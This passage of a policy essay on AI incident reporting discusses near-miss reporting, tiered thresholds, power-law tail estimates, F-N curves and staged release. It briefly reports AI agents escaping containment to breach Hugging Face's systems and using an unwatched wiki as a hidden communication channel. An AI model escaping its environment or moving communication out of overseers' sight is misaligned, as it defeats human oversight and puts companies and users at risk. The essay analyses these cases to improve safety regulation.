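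Near misses are most informative when only luck separates them from a disaster. Suppose an agent that escapes from its test environment has a 1 in 300 chance of causing a disaster. If agents escape 30 times a year, they would cause a disaster about once every ten years. After the first year, a regulator who receives reports of escapes would have about 30 cases to study, while one who receives only reports of disasters would have a 90% chance of having none. The first regulator could learn from those cases how agents escape, but not how likely an escape is to cause a disaster, because that depends on what the agents could have done next.

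The attack on Hugging Face looks like a near miss of this kind for a much larger harm. The agents breached the company's systems but, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), stole no customer data. Agents with the same access and a different goal might have taken some. The wiki is a weaker example because 18,000 posts on an abandoned site have no obvious route to a disaster. It is still useful because it shows that agents had a communication channel nobody was watching.

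A sensible rule would select near misses by the type of failure rather than by their number. A developer could report every case in which an agent left its permitted environment or disabled a safeguard, and leave out the far more common cases in which a filter blocked a rude reply. AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The Code of Practice calls for them only as part of a report on a serious incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists them among the patterns that a provider should describe in that report.

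### Several thresholds instead of one

Proposals for better reporting differ mainly in whether companies would have to report near misses and whether regulators could use the reports against them. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Covering incidents at those stages would have removed the doubt over July's attack. By contrast, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would impose a legal duty only after deployment, so it could miss an attack by an unreleased model. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.

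Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems are meant both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible for them. A company that expects a fine has less reason to volunteer its mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Using several channels can also uncover more incidents than using one. A proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would combine mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public.

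Candid reports carry a legal risk whatever the channel. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as other developers. GovAI therefore suggests trying safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early. That protection could also shield a careless company, so it would need to cover the act of reporting and not the harm itself.

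These ideas can be combined in a three-level system. Companies would report severe incidents, and near misses that could have become severe, within days. They would send short standard reports on moderate incidents and only counts of the rest, along with usage figures. Regulators could also request details of a random sample of the minor incidents. The counts would supply the incident rates that a single high threshold would miss. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) already describes finding harmful patterns early as one purpose of reporting.

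A regulator could set the boundary for short reports without guessing α, by choosing the severity that produces about 100 reports a year and adjusting it annually. That is enough reports to estimate α with a standard error of about a tenth of its value. With 10,000 incidents a year and α = 1.2, the boundary would be about 46 people harmed. The number of reports matters because regulators have few staff. When the EU's new enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web. If all 10,000 incidents required full reports, each person would have about 278 to review a year.

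### Limits on expected harm and on large events

A wrong decision to deploy may be harder to reverse than a wrong reporting threshold, so developers need some definition of unacceptable harm before they deploy. They don't always give one. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case never defined the term, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as over $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

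The Code of Practice also leaves much of this decision to developers. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to define risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk, justify both, and apply them before release.

A threshold could limit expected harm, which is the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. It could also limit the probability that harm exceeds a given level. Suppose one system harms 1,000 people a year in separate minor incidents, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of harming a million people at once. Both are expected to harm an average of 1,000 people a year, but a limit on the chance of harming more than 100,000 people could rule out the second system while allowing the first.

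Whether that difference is justified depends on whether a person harmed in a disaster should count for more than one harmed alone. If everyone counts equally, expected harm seems the right measure. But a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals or bankrupt the company that should compensate the victims, which adds harm that a count of victims leaves out.

Heavy tails also make expected harm hard to estimate, which is a separate and more practical reason to doubt it as a basis for thresholds. For a power law with tail exponent α and a minimum of one person harmed, the mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. Suppose an analyst estimates α at 1.2 from 100 incidents, with a 95% interval from about 0.97 to 1.43. The mean is six people per incident at the central estimate, about 3.3 at the upper end of the interval, and infinite at the lower end. Capping harm at the world's population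 makes the mean at the lower end finite, but it is still about 34, ten times the figure at the upper end. A developer could therefore meet or exceed a limit on expected harm depending on which α it chose from within the interval.

The probability that an incident exceeds a given size is also uncertain, but less so for sizes close to those in the data. With the same interval, the chance that an incident harms more than 1,000 people is between about 1 in 800 and 1 in 20,000. For more than a million people, it is between about 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 400 million. A limit on this probability is therefore easier to check at 1,000 people than at a million.

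### Frequency-number curves

Safety regulators for chemical plants and other industrial sites often use a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. It plots the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people against N, with both axes logarithmic. Adding up these frequencies for every N from 1 upward gives the expected deaths per year, so regulators can use the same curve to check a limit on expected deaths and a limit on the frequency of large accidents.

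In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive has treated a risk as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. If deaths per fatal accident followed a power law with α = 1.2, a site could have a fatal accident at most about once every 46 years and stay within this limit.

A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites set a frequency limit that fell as the number of deaths rose. It allowed accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and those with 100 or more once in 10 million years, so accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times rarer. With a tail exponent of α = 1.2, they are only about 16 times rarer. A site that just met the limit for ten deaths would therefore be at about six times the limit for 100 deaths and 40 times the limit for 1,000. Making all accidents less frequent would raise the size at which the site exceeds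 the limit, but only a cap on accident size could keep it within the limit at every size.

Evans and Verlander argued in 1997 that F-N limits can produce inconsistent decisions, because a system fails if even one point on its curve is above the line, however safe it is otherwise. A system just below the line everywhere would pass, even if its expected harm were much higher. It also matters whether the limit applies to each deployment or to all deployments together. If 1,000 separate AI deployments each have a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 people, society should expect such an accident every five years on average.

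### How scale changes the largest event

The typical largest incident grows with the number of incidents, as the largest recorded losses do. At α = 1.2, a hundredfold rise in incidents makes it

100^(1/1.2) ≈ 46

times larger. A trial with 100 incidents would typically have a largest incident of about 46 people harmed, whereas a full release with 10,000 incidents would have one of about 2,150. The chance of at least one incident that harms more than 10,000 people rises from 0.16% to about 15%.

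A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a full release will be safe, even if the product stays the same. Some harms may also appear only at scale. For example, a test with five agents could not have shown how 1,200 would use a shared message board.

Staged release still limits the damage while the developer learns. If a flaw affects everyone who has the product, releasing it to 1% of users first reduces the largest possible event by a factor of 100. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers first and waited for problems, it would have crashed 85,000. The external review of DeepMind's safety case cites this outage as an example of a single routine change causing severe harm without any deception.

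Fast shutdown helps when harm accumulates over time. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the code after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Shutdown would have helped CrowdStrike's customers less, because withdrawing the update could not restart computers that had already crashed.

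Caps on use, such as a limit on the total amount an agent can spend, make the remaining risk smaller and easier to estimate. Suppose a safeguard stops every incident once it has harmed 1,000 people. At α = 1.2, it reduces the mean harm per incident only from 6 to 4.7. But for α between 1.0 and 1.4, the mean ranges from 3.3 to 7.9 with the cap and from 3.5 to infinity without it. If the cap works, expected harm can therefore be used as a criterion again.

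Using varied systems makes failures more frequent but smaller. In the earlier example, 1,000 chatbots on one model had a 1% chance of all sharing a serious flaw. If they were split evenly across ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the average number of chatbots that fail would be the same. The chance of some failure would rise to almost 10%, but the chance of all 1,000 failing would be negligible. In practice the benefit is smaller, since different models often make the same errors, and ten models cost more to test and maintain than one.

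### The costs of caution

Each of these measures delays or reduces the benefits of the system. If a medical AI system would prevent 100 deaths a month at full use, keeping it at 10% of that use for three months would result in 270 more deaths. That could be worthwhile if the trial prevented a larger disaster, but a regulator who looked only at the tail would not count those deaths. Low reporting thresholds take up engineers' time, and a company may look less hard for problems if each one it finds creates paperwork. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file.

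A more fundamental objection is that estimates of the tail are too uncertain to justify any particular threshold. This is true of thresholds for harms far larger than any in the data. Nobody can tell from 100 incidents whether the chance that an incident harms a million people is 1 in 600,000 or 1 in 400 million, so a rule that depended on the difference would be arbitrary. When data are missing, the Code of Practice applies the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before the evidence is complete. But the principle does not specify how much evidence is enough to release a system, and someone could use it to block almost anything.

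Deciding whether to move to the next stage of a release takes much less information. Suppose the next stage will have ten times as many incidents as all the earlier stages combined, and the causes of harm stay the same. The chance that its largest incident will be more than ten times as large as any so far is about 9% if α is 2, 39% if α is 1.2, and 50% if α is 1. With a heavy tail, an incident that large is a realistic possibility even if the developer doesn't know the exact value of α. If the worst incident so far harmed 50 people, the developer should ask whether it could cope with one that harms 500, and expand more slowly or add a cap if it could not.
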